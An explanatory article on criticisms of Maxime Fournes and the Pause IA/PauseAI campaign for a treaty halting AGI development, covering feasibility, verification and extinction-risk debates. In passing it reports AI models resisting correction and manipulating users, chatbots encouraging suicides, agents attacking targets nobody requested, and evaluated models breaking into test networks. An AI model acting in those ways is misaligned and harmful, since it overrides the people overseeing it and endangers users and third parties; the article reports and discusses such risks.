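# Criticisms of Maxime Fournes and Pause IA, and their replies

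## Who Maxime Fournes is and what Pause IA asks for

Maxime Fournes is a former machine-learning researcher who campaigns for an international treaty to suspend the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, an AI system that can do whatever a human expert can. In 2024 he founded the association Pause IA, the French branch of the international organisation PauseAI. He has run PauseAI since December 2025.

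### From machine learning to campaigning

Fournes studied at the engineering school Centrale Lyon, took a master's degree in mathematics at Cambridge, and then spent about twelve years in machine learning, in which programs learn from data. He specialised in deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, and led a research team at Two Sigma, an American hedge fund. In a 2026 interview with Télécom Paris Alumni, the graduates' association of a Paris engineering school, he said that the speed of AI progress began to strike him between 2020 and 2022. He stopped work in 2022 and took a sabbatical year to think about where it was leading. During that year, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. Fournes describes this as his awakening, when he came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within five to ten years.

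PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* gives a slightly different account. It dates his alarm to 2022 and to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and adds that he joined PauseAI in November 2023. This difference matters less than his professional background, which is in finance. Neither account mentions a job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the three companies he names when he describes the race.

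### Three organisations with nearly the same name

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold, and still chairs its board, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

Pause IA ("IA" is French for "AI") is a Paris association. Its profile on the jobs site makesense, *Pause IA*, gives its purpose as alerting citizens and the French authorities to the dangers of the AI race and urging them to oppose it. Fournes says he founded the association, but *AI*, a podcast by the company delaware, introduced him as a co-founder. According to PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, the association has its own board, but its director answers to PauseAI's organising director.

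Fournes no longer leads the French branch. Clémence Peyrot, who had managed campaigns at the animal advocacy organisation PAZ, succeeded him as director when he moved to the international post, and PauseAI lists her as its head for France. Télécom Paris Alumni used his old title, "president of Pause AI France", in the heading of its interview with him, although he says in it that he has been global CEO since December.

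PauseAI US is a separate organization whose executive director is Holly Elmore. PauseAI lists it among its national chapters, which can cause confusion, but Fournes calls it very independent. Matilda da Rui and Fournes began a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by saying it was about PauseAI, not PauseAI US, which has different leaders and a different approach. Criticism of what PauseAI US has done therefore doesn't necessarily apply to Fournes.

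PauseAI is a small organisation. Fournes says it has about 15 chapters in 15 countries, mostly in Europe, with the most active in France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain and Australia. He puts its total receipts since 2023 at about €700,000, including about €150,000 from individuals. Well over half of the money came from one donor, the Future of Life Institute, which gave $500,000 in 2025 and was behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. PauseAI advertised the post of French director at €45,000 to €60,000 a year. At that rate, its total receipts would pay a little over a dozen people for one year.

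### The risks he has in mind

Fournes set out his position most fully in *Ni anti-tech, ni techno-optimiste*, an interview that the Belgian research group Gresea published in its review in March 2026. He seems to have given it around December 2025. He defines AGI, following a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as a system that equals or exceeds the human level on every dimension of intelligence that recognised tests can measure. He says today's systems have an odd profile by that standard, above adults on some dimensions and below children on others.

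Superintelligence usually means a system well beyond human ability, but Fournes thinks AGI would already be a form of it. His reason is that a machine with human-level skills would also work around the clock, process information perhaps fifty times faster than a person and exist in as many copies as its owner wanted to run. He wants the halt to come before AGI because he sees no safe stage at human level where everyone could stop and take stock.

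He sorts the risks into three classes:

- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance through automated cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass disinformation.
- **Systemic risks:** wide access to powerful AI damages society without anyone intending it, for instance when jobs disappear faster than people can adapt or institutions come to depend on systems they do not understand.
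- **Loss of control:** AI systems act against their makers' intentions, and people lose the ability to correct them.

Speaking to Gresea, Fournes classed the last of these under accidents and called it both the best-supported and the most worrying part of the research. It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and values its makers intend. Because engineers train a neural network rather than build it piece by piece, Fournes argues, they do not really know what it has learned or how it will behave in a new situation. Some of his examples have already happened: he cites tests in which current models resisted correction or manipulated users, and the suicides of teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots that ended up encouraging them.

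Fournes defines an existential risk as an event that would kill more than 95% of humanity or permanently destroy civilisation's potential. A catastrophic risk, in his usage, is a less severe event that would cause more than a million deaths or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He puts the 2008 financial crisis in that category, so when he warns of a catastrophe, he may mean an event on that scale rather than human extinction.

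### What would stop and what would continue

Fournes wants to stop development aimed at AGI or superintelligence, and he often denies wanting the general halt to AI that the word "pause" suggests. People could keep using existing systems, and research would continue. Development would shift to specialised systems for fields like medicine, science and education, which he expects to be easier to understand, audit and predict. He describes himself as pro-technology and says PauseAI judges each kind of AI on its merits. He accepts open release, which lets anyone run a model, until models become dangerous. He compares releasing dangerous models to handing out plans for a nuclear bomb. He wants older and simpler systems, such as the recommendation algorithms of YouTube and Facebook, to be public and open to audit.

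Described this way, the pause depends on what a company is aiming at, and an inspector cannot measure an aim. The written proposal is more concrete. PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed, and counted a system as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network;
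- its training used more than 10^25 operations of compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training or running a model;
- its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, fall outside the ban. A treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and this new agency would have to approve deployments and any new training run above a certain size. PauseAI gave one billion parameters as an example of that size. This is very low, since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. The permit system could therefore cover models far smaller than those that worry Fournes, perhaps including some of the specialised systems he wants to encourage. PauseAI did not say whether its exemption for narrow AI applies to the permits as well as the ban.

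The same document is in tension with his assurance that research would continue. Looking ahead to a time when anyone could train a dangerous model cheaply, PauseAI suggested considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on advances in computer hardware. These suggestions are for later, not part of the immediate demand, and Fournes does not repeat them in the two interviews. But a critic who fears that a pause would end up restricting research can cite them.

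By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and was asking for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems. This was probably wise, since a benchmark from March 2023 was becoming outdated, but the new wording leaves unclear how powerful a system must be for the pause to apply.

The set of countries that would have to sign has also narrowed. The 2024 proposal called for every member state of the United Nations to sign, but Fournes told Gresea that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to impose a moratorium on the whole world. Pause IA's most recent large action focuses on those two countries. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the association called a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. The organisers' appeal,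 published in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to stop the AI arms race when they met in China a few days later.

Short of a treaty, Fournes supports the European Union's AI Act and wants governments to go further. He wants to require companies to get permission before any training run above a compute threshold, and to have independent evaluators test models before release. He also wants an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities. He complains that the Act sorts AI by use and ignores capability. This is only partly right, because the Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He is right that it does not require anyone to get permission before training such a model.

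### How the pause would be used, and how it would end

Fournes calls the pause a means of regaining control, not an end in itself, and lists four tasks for it. Researchers would turn to specialised AI. Companies would have to follow the risk management practices already used in aviation and nuclear power, which include independent assessment and demonstrating before deployment that the risk is below an acceptable threshold. Funders would concentrate resources on alignment research, which he considers chronically underfunded. Societies would democratically debate what future they want through citizens' conventions, public consultations and parliaments. He says a handful of competing companies now make that choice for everyone.

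Work towards AGI could resume only after the problems of alignment and governance had been solved. To solve alignment, developers would have to demonstrate, in a way others can verify, that an AI pursues exactly the goal they gave it, understands and respects human values, and will not cause harm nobody foresaw. Governance would still need solving because even a perfectly obedient AGI would give whoever controlled it enormous power, including the power to automate all human work. Fournes wants answers before AGI is built on who controls such a system, how to share wealth when labour is no longer needed, and how to prevent an unprecedented concentration of power, because he says the balance of power will already be fixed afterwards.

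The alignment condition is much stricter than the standard Fournes borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Regulators in those industries accept a small known risk, and nobody asks an aircraft maker to prove that its product will never have an unforeseen bad effect. If read literally, his condition may be impossible for any complex technology to meet. The governance condition has a different weakness. He names the questions that need answers, but no test or institution that would decide when someone had answered them.

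The pause therefore has no fixed length and might never end. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that alignment may be unsolvable, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. Fournes told Gresea that researchers have no clear route to a solution, even for the distant future. He also says that after the pause, humanity would choose whether to create entities more intelligent than itself at all. "Pause" is a fair word in that the halt has conditions for lifting it, but it misleadingly suggests a short, fixed period such as six months or two years.

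### The objections

Critics make three main objections to the campaign. First, they say a pause is infeasible because rival powers will not agree to one, and any country that stopped alone would hand the lead to the others. Pause IA disputes this in *La faisabilité d'une pause*. Second, they say talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI is already doing. *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (Noyon, 2026) lists among these the deskilling of work, the concentration of wealth, the carbon footprint of data centres and the industry's ties to the military. Third, they say marches and public campaigning are unlikely to move the governments and companies that would have to act.

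These critics range from AI executives to left-wing critics of technology, and their reasons differ. An executive may reject a pause for fear of losing ground to a Chinese competitor. Le Mouton numérique, an anti-capitalist French collective whose interview follows Fournes's in the same issue of Gresea's review, wants less digital technology. It traces the harms of AI to relations of domination under capitalism, which a treaty on superintelligence would not change. Many of the critics have never mentioned Pause IA and are attacking the idea of a pause, or of extinction risk, in general.

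## Would a pause be impossible, or hand the lead to other countries?

People who call a pause unrealistic may mean that a country that stopped alone would lose ground, that the United States and China will never agree to stop together, or that nobody could enforce an agreement if they did. Fournes now largely concedes the first point, so his campaign depends on whether the two countries could reach an agreement and check that the other was keeping it.

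### Stopping alone

In France this worry is older than Pause IA. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron warned that if Europe regulated AI faster and harder than its competitors, it would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Mistral, the leading French developer of language models, lobbied that year against binding rules for general-purpose models. Both were objecting to the EU's AI Act, which is much milder than a pause, so their argument should apply even more strongly to a halt. But they were worried about Europe restricting itself more than its competitors did, whereas the halt Fournes wants would mainly affect American and Chinese companies.

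In the United States, the argument is about China. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years. On this view, an American halt would use up the lead when it mattered most. Anthropic has made the same case with two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies tighten controls on computing power and establish a commanding lead, and one in which they don't and China competes near the frontier. Anthropic has an obvious interest because it sells the technology that a pause would hold back, but plenty of people without that interest agree. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America must win the race. None of these arguments is aimed at Pause IA.

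Fournes partly agrees with this criticism. He told Gresea that without international coordination, whoever regulates is at a disadvantage. In June 2026 he told Télécom Paris alumni that nobody can really slow this kind of technology unilaterally. If the United States regulated alone, he said, it would hamper itself while research continued in China, and the world would face the same problem with a different country.

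His organisation, Pause IA, once argued that a global agreement was not yet strictly necessary. *La faisabilité d'une pause*, undated but probably from 2024, argued that rules in the United States, or even only in California, could bring about a pause, and that China and everyone else seemed far behind and could join a treaty later. In October 2024, PauseAI similarly wrote that individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should implement this measure right now". It added that nobody could expect a country to hold back for long while its competitors carried on.

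So a global treaty was already the goal, but the idea that American rules might be enough for the time being has been abandoned. In a forum post urging people to drop everything and lobby, Fournes asked for Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and for Britain to convene a summit. He wrote that other governments could act within their own borders and press the United States to join. PauseAI also called a demonstration in Brussels in February 2026 to ask the EU to start treaty negotiations. One guess is that progress by Chinese companies explains the change, since the older argument relied on China being far behind. Fournes has not attributed the change to criticism.

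### Why a treaty differs from a good example

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps to show what the disagreement is about. Two countries each choose whether to race towards AGI or pause. Winning alone is worth 10, falling behind is a loss of 10, and a joint pause or a tie that ends safely is worth 0. If either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which is a loss of 100 for each country.

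If the other country pauses, a country that races gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 100 with probability p. Racing is worthwhile only when 10(1 − p) exceeds 100p, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If the other country races, the catastrophe threatens everyone anyway and pausing only adds the loss from falling behind, so racing is always better.

| What the two countries do | Your expected result if p = 5% | Your expected result if p = 20% |
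|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| You race, the other pauses | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| You pause, the other races | −14.5 | −28 |

Stopping alone gives the worst result in both columns. At 20% risk, though, neither country wants to race if it trusts the other to pause, so a treaty could hold if each side could check on the other. The trust required depends heavily on the risk. At 20%, a country does better to pause unless it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the other is secretly racing. At 10%, it does better to race once it puts that chance at just over 10%.

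The treaty is harder to keep at 5%. Both countries would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each could gain 4.5 by cheating. Inspections would be enough only if they came with a penalty larger than 4.5.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, racing against a country that has paused is the better choice only when p is below about 1%. If winning is worth 50 instead of 10, racing is better up to 33%. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump on the stakes: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Fournes denies that there is such a prize. He told Gresea that humanity would probably not survive an unaligned superintelligence, whoever built it. His claim is only about unaligned systems, and a government that trusts its own companies to align theirs will put p much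 lower than he does. Fournes offers a 3% chance of extinction as a very optimistic figure. That is below the 9% threshold and so favours racing, although a loss of 100 is probably too small for extinction.

The model also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If one racer creates a 10% risk and two create a 25% risk, a country's average loss is 19 if it stops alone and 25 if it races, so stopping alone is better. Fournes told Télécom Paris alumni that the race itself creates the most severe dangers, because companies afraid of losing ground cut their safety research. If he is right, a country that stopped alone might do some good, and his 2026 position concedes more to his critics than it needs to.

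### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Marcus Abramovitch raised this objection against PauseAI specifically. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion Eevee (2024) started, he called a pause of any meaningful length incredibly unlikely. He also thought it was a poor thing to ask for, because other rules, such as chip registries and compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, would slow companies down and bring further benefits. Some people inside the movement are not much more hopeful. Gould, a member of PauseAI Australia, first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15% and later raised his estimate, but to "nowhere near 50%".

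Fournes has two replies. He told Télécom Paris alumni that AI companies are creating a self-fulfilling prophecy by presenting the race as inevitable, and that a pause would happen if enough people believed in it. The two-country example partly supports this, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But those are two governments' expectations of each other, and a campaign in Paris can influence them only indirectly.

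He has also described the demand for a pause as partly a means to other ends. He wrote in a forum comment that a movement needs one simple demand, and that if the public understood the risks, it would also support red lines, an international agency or the means to verify an agreement. This is a reasonable answer to Abramovitch, who wants such measures. It also means that the campaign could be worthwhile without a treaty, but it does not show that a treaty is feasible.

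Fournes argues that a pause is feasible because China understands the risks better than the United States does, AI researchers in important Chinese government posts are pushing for a treaty, and China, being behind, would gain from a pause. He did not name any of these researchers to Gresea. His argument about China's interest is plausible, but it weakens his case in Washington, because a pause would help China by removing the American lead, which American policy aims to keep.

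The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These are small steps, but two years earlier PauseAI was planning around summits hosted by third countries.

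The Paris marchers had wanted Trump and Xi to stop the AI race when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,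 Bessent says* (2026).

That agreement would leave companies free to train whatever they liked. Washington had also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. Xi's position fits what Fournes says about China, though Xi gives up little by calling for safety, but Trump's position is the opposite of what Fournes needs.

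### Slowing down instead of stopping

The AI industry moved further than the two governments in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a worldwide system that would let developers agree to slow or suspend their work without fear that a rival would overtake them, according to franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP has since recommended that Washington use its talks with China to prepare ways to verify such an arrangement.

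In September, Amodei (2026) proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to set common limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed, and asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself when Amodei's company was winning the race.

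This is not support for Fournes's pause, since Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. These reasons mostly explain why a pause would be undesirable. His claim that a pause is infeasible is harder to reconcile with his own plan, which also needs a verifiable deal with China.

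Amodei's plan faces a problem similar to the one Fournes faces in Washington. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while the United States keeps its export controls, so China would have to accept limits that preserve an American lead. China has little reason to agree unless it fears the technology more than it minds losing, and in that case Amodei is relying on the same argument as Fournes.

### What earlier treaties had going for them

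Pause IA cites agreements on ozone, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation, outer space and human cloning as evidence that rivals can give up a technology. Such treaties are common, but their value as precedents depends on what the signatories gave up and how anyone could detect cheating.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Pause IA says their emissions have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. A few large companies made most of these chemicals, and manufacturers could develop substitutes to sell to the same customers. Scientists could also detect violations in the air. When emissions of one banned gas unexpectedly rose in the 2010s, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions there later fell. Fournes proposes specialised AI as a substitute for AGI. That might meet a hospital's needs,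 but a government that wants general military and economic superiority would still have a reason to cheat, and air measurements can't detect training runs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to AI because it deals with military power and with research that has peaceful uses, but it is a discouraging precedent. Nuclear powers could give up germ weapons more easily because they had another deterrent. The convention also has no system of inspections, so it gave countries no reliable way to check that others had stopped, which both sides need to do in the two-country example. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for about two decades. Ken Alibek, who helped to run that programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Pause IA cites the 185 countries that have ratified the convention, but ratification is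 weak evidence of compliance.

### Could anyone enforce it?

PauseAI would verify a treaty mainly by monitoring hardware. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Pause IA argues that governments could track these chips as they track nuclear weapons materials, because so few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Pause IA says only TSMC, in Taiwan, can manufacture the most advanced chips and only Nvidia designs the most powerful ones. PauseAI would also inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use, encourage whistleblowers and require chips to report their location. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such tools would let the two countries slow down without having to trust each other.

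ASML's monopoly is real, but the claim about Nvidia is too strong, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. Huawei also makes AI chips in China without ASML's most advanced machines. Controlling the Western supply chain would therefore not be enough to police China, and a treaty would need inspectors there. The existing controls also let some technology through. Feith told the Senate that smuggling and loopholes suggest vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology have reached China.

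Still, China probably has less computing power to hide, if Amodei is right that it is years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. Large data centres are also hard to conceal, because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat.

A more basic weakness of a fixed limit on computing power is that, as algorithms improve, training an equally capable model takes less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, and would fall below PauseAI's limit of 10^25 after about fifteen months. To hold capabilities steady, an agency would have to lower that limit to about 2.8 × 10^23 within two years, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Inspectors would then have to monitor far more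 organisations, many of them with no interest in AGI.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has already trained a model below PauseAI's limit that beat the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks. The model, V3, was released in December 2024 and trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the limit.

Researchers use large amounts of compute to find and test better algorithms, though, so a cap that covered their experiments would probably slow efficiency gains too. The sixfold yearly gain comes from an industry working at full speed, and a limit might weaken more slowly during a real pause, which helps PauseAI's case.

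How much more slowly depends on what researchers could still do. Fournes wants research on specialised systems to continue, which makes enforcement harder because a better training method for those systems often works for general ones as well. PauseAI's own example of a dangerous breakthrough is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, the kind of useful, specialised work Fournes would encourage. PauseAI has suggested limits on publication, modelled on bans on illegal pornography. These might preserve the cap, but only by censoring some of the research Fournes promises to protect.

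Efficiency gains would not weaken PauseAI's separate test of expected capabilities, but that test is hard to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model will be able to do, so a ban would be easiest to enforce in its first few years. It would therefore suit the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for better than a halt that lasts until someone has solved alignment and governance.

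## Does warning of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often make three charges together: that campaigners exaggerate the danger, that their warnings advertise AI companies' products, and that they draw attention away from exploited workers, surveillance, pollution and concentrated wealth. Any of these could be true without the others. Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist who co-directs the Brussels institute FARI, rejects the first and accepts the second. When Gresea asked him about Fournes's campaign by name, he said he shared the alarm of Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and that the real risk was loss of control. He added that AI companies exploit such scientists' warnings for their own purposes. He didn't say whether he wanted a pause.

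### Do campaigners exaggerate the danger?

Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, doesn't believe in superintelligence. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), she argued that language models don't understand the world, can only react, and will never produce a plan of action. She was attacking big technology companies and didn't mention Pause IA, but if she is right, Fournes is worrying about something that today's methods can't build.

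Devillers's technical prediction now looks wrong. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. They did original security research along the way. It is hard to see how a system could do this without something that works like a plan. Devillers also said that a chatbot can imitate sympathy without understanding that its user is desperate, and the hacking results don't count against that.

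Rémi Noyon accepts that people who fear extinction describe how it might happen, but he objects that their examples mostly involve AI amplifying existing threats, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, while their conclusion is that a superintelligence takes over. In the examples, AI is another weapon people use against each other, whereas a superintelligence would have power over everyone. Noyon mainly cites the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the scenarios of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, but the criticism fits Fournes fairly well. Fournes's concrete cases include a largely automated cyberattack on about thirty companies, and he concludes that humanity would probably not survive.

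Noyon makes the gap look wider than it is, though, by describing the takeover as the choice of a sentient machine. In Bersini's example, an AI told to optimise its production diverts electricity from a hospital, as a kind of "rational bug", and it needs no sentience to do so. Fournes expects people to delegate more and more decisions until they make none, which doesn't require a hostile machine either. These possibilities lie somewhere between Noyon's two cases, but Fournes didn't give Gresea the steps that would lead from them to extinction.

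Noyon also questions his own scepticism. He recalls that many geologists, used to thinking in long cycles, were slow to accept that people could alter the atmosphere. He wonders whether his amused embarrassment at developers who say they are building "god in a box" is the same kind of mistake.

#### The 30% figure

Fournes told Gresea that AI safety researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 30% on average. He gave no source, but the figure matches a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their average answer to one of his two questions was about 30%. Some very high answers pulled up the average, and the median was about 20%.

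If this is the source, Fournes has also changed the question. Bensinger asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. That includes extinction, but also bad futures in which people survive.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They heard from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5% and the average about 14%. Low response rates weaken both surveys, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, and neither group has a record of successfully forecasting anything like this.

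Fournes could use the lower figure without weakening his argument much, since he said that even 3% would justify an unprecedented mobilisation. A 3% chance of eight billion deaths is 240 million expected deaths. The 30% figure he attributes to "researchers who work in AI safety" is roughly accurate for a small group selected for its concern, but quoting it invites the charge of exaggeration.

#### Is the field unanimous?

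Fournes also said that AI safety research unanimously concludes that AI poses catastrophic and existential risks. People who think the risk negligible rarely go into the field, so some agreement is unsurprising. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Fournes recommends as a good summary, records disagreement about loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it severe enough to deserve attention.

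AI experts in general disagree more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. One respondent objected that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", and another thought the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This helps Fournes a little, because some of the disagreement may come from not knowing the arguments. But majority agreement that catastrophic risks deserve concern falls far short of unanimity about extinction.

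#### Does risk rise with capability?

Fournes argues that exponential growth in what AI can do brings exponential growth in risk. He told Gresea that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone doubles every four to seven months, and had gone from 30 minutes to two hours in a year. These figures resemble measurements by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and looks for the length at which the AI succeeds in about half its attempts. A two-hour task may therefore take the AI only minutes.

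At Fournes's rate, a task length of two hours in late 2025 would have grown to between about 7 and 16 hours a year later. By December 2026 the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he was right about the trend.

The evidence on risk is less uniform. In cybersecurity, the risk rose very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute says a model first beat its small, weakly defended test network in April 2026, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never beat its hardest network. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was beating that network at a median cost of $168. A real attack would be harder, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model extra access, but newer models still succeeded where the earlier one had failed.

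*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI help completed a core set of tasks, against about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not significant. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed a modest benefit, and the models were more than a year older than those in the institute's cyber tests. But it does show why a model can be capable without posing an equally large risk. A novice who gets good advice still has to handle cells and equipment, while an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself.

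### Do the warnings advertise AI?

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has made this charge more persistently than anyone else in French industry. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he told Le Monde that warnings of extreme risks were mostly "distraction tactics" and that the risks were still science fiction. *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* presents this as his answer to OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Mensch thought the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and pointed out that the people talking about extreme risks controlled the tools that could have this influence.

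By June he had made a more specific accusation, calling the American companies' warnings "fear marketing" and saying the companies wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for some rivals' negligence (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). He also said that AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and that companies need systems to contain them. Here he came much closer to Fournes's worry about control than he had in February, when he talked of science fiction.

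Mensch has interests of his own, since Mistral supplies its customers with systems for monitoring agents and has no plans to slow down. In October he again played down apocalyptic risks and promised to catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). His rivals' interests are just as plain. Noyon cites the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, which argues that claims of imminent AGI keep investment flowing. He also notes that Amodei's warnings grew more urgent as stock market listings approached. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling defences against the sort of attacks their own technology makes easier.

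Fournes answers that the argument didn't come from these companies. Independent researchers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, developed it first, and he says many safety researchers work for modest salaries at nonprofits when they could earn millions in industry. He is right about the origin, but the researchers and the companies were never as separate as this suggests. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. People who warned about superintelligence therefore helped, however unwillingly, to persuade others to build it. The modest salaries are evidence that the researchers are sincere, but they don't show that the argument is correct.

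Two of Fournes's supporting claims are weak. He said that OpenAI used to tell the US Congress that AI posed no risk, while telling the public that it posed existential risks the company would manage. But in May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for a licensing agency. Fournes also said, around December 2025, that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped talking about existential risk about a year and a half earlier because it was bad publicity. That claim was soon out of date. Amodei published a long essay on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026, Altman called for an international agency modelled on the nuclear one in February, and by September Amodei was proposing a slowdown.

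The charge that extinction warnings are marketing for AI companies doesn't fit Pause IA, which sells no AI and wants to stop the companies' most valuable projects. The charge of protecting monopolies fits even less well. If governments limited the power of new models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop at the limit, while Mistral could keep improving until it caught up. That charge fits PauseAI's proposed permits better, because the paperwork would burden a small developer more than a rich one. Pause IA may also help the companies unintentionally if investors take its warnings as confirmation that AGI is close.

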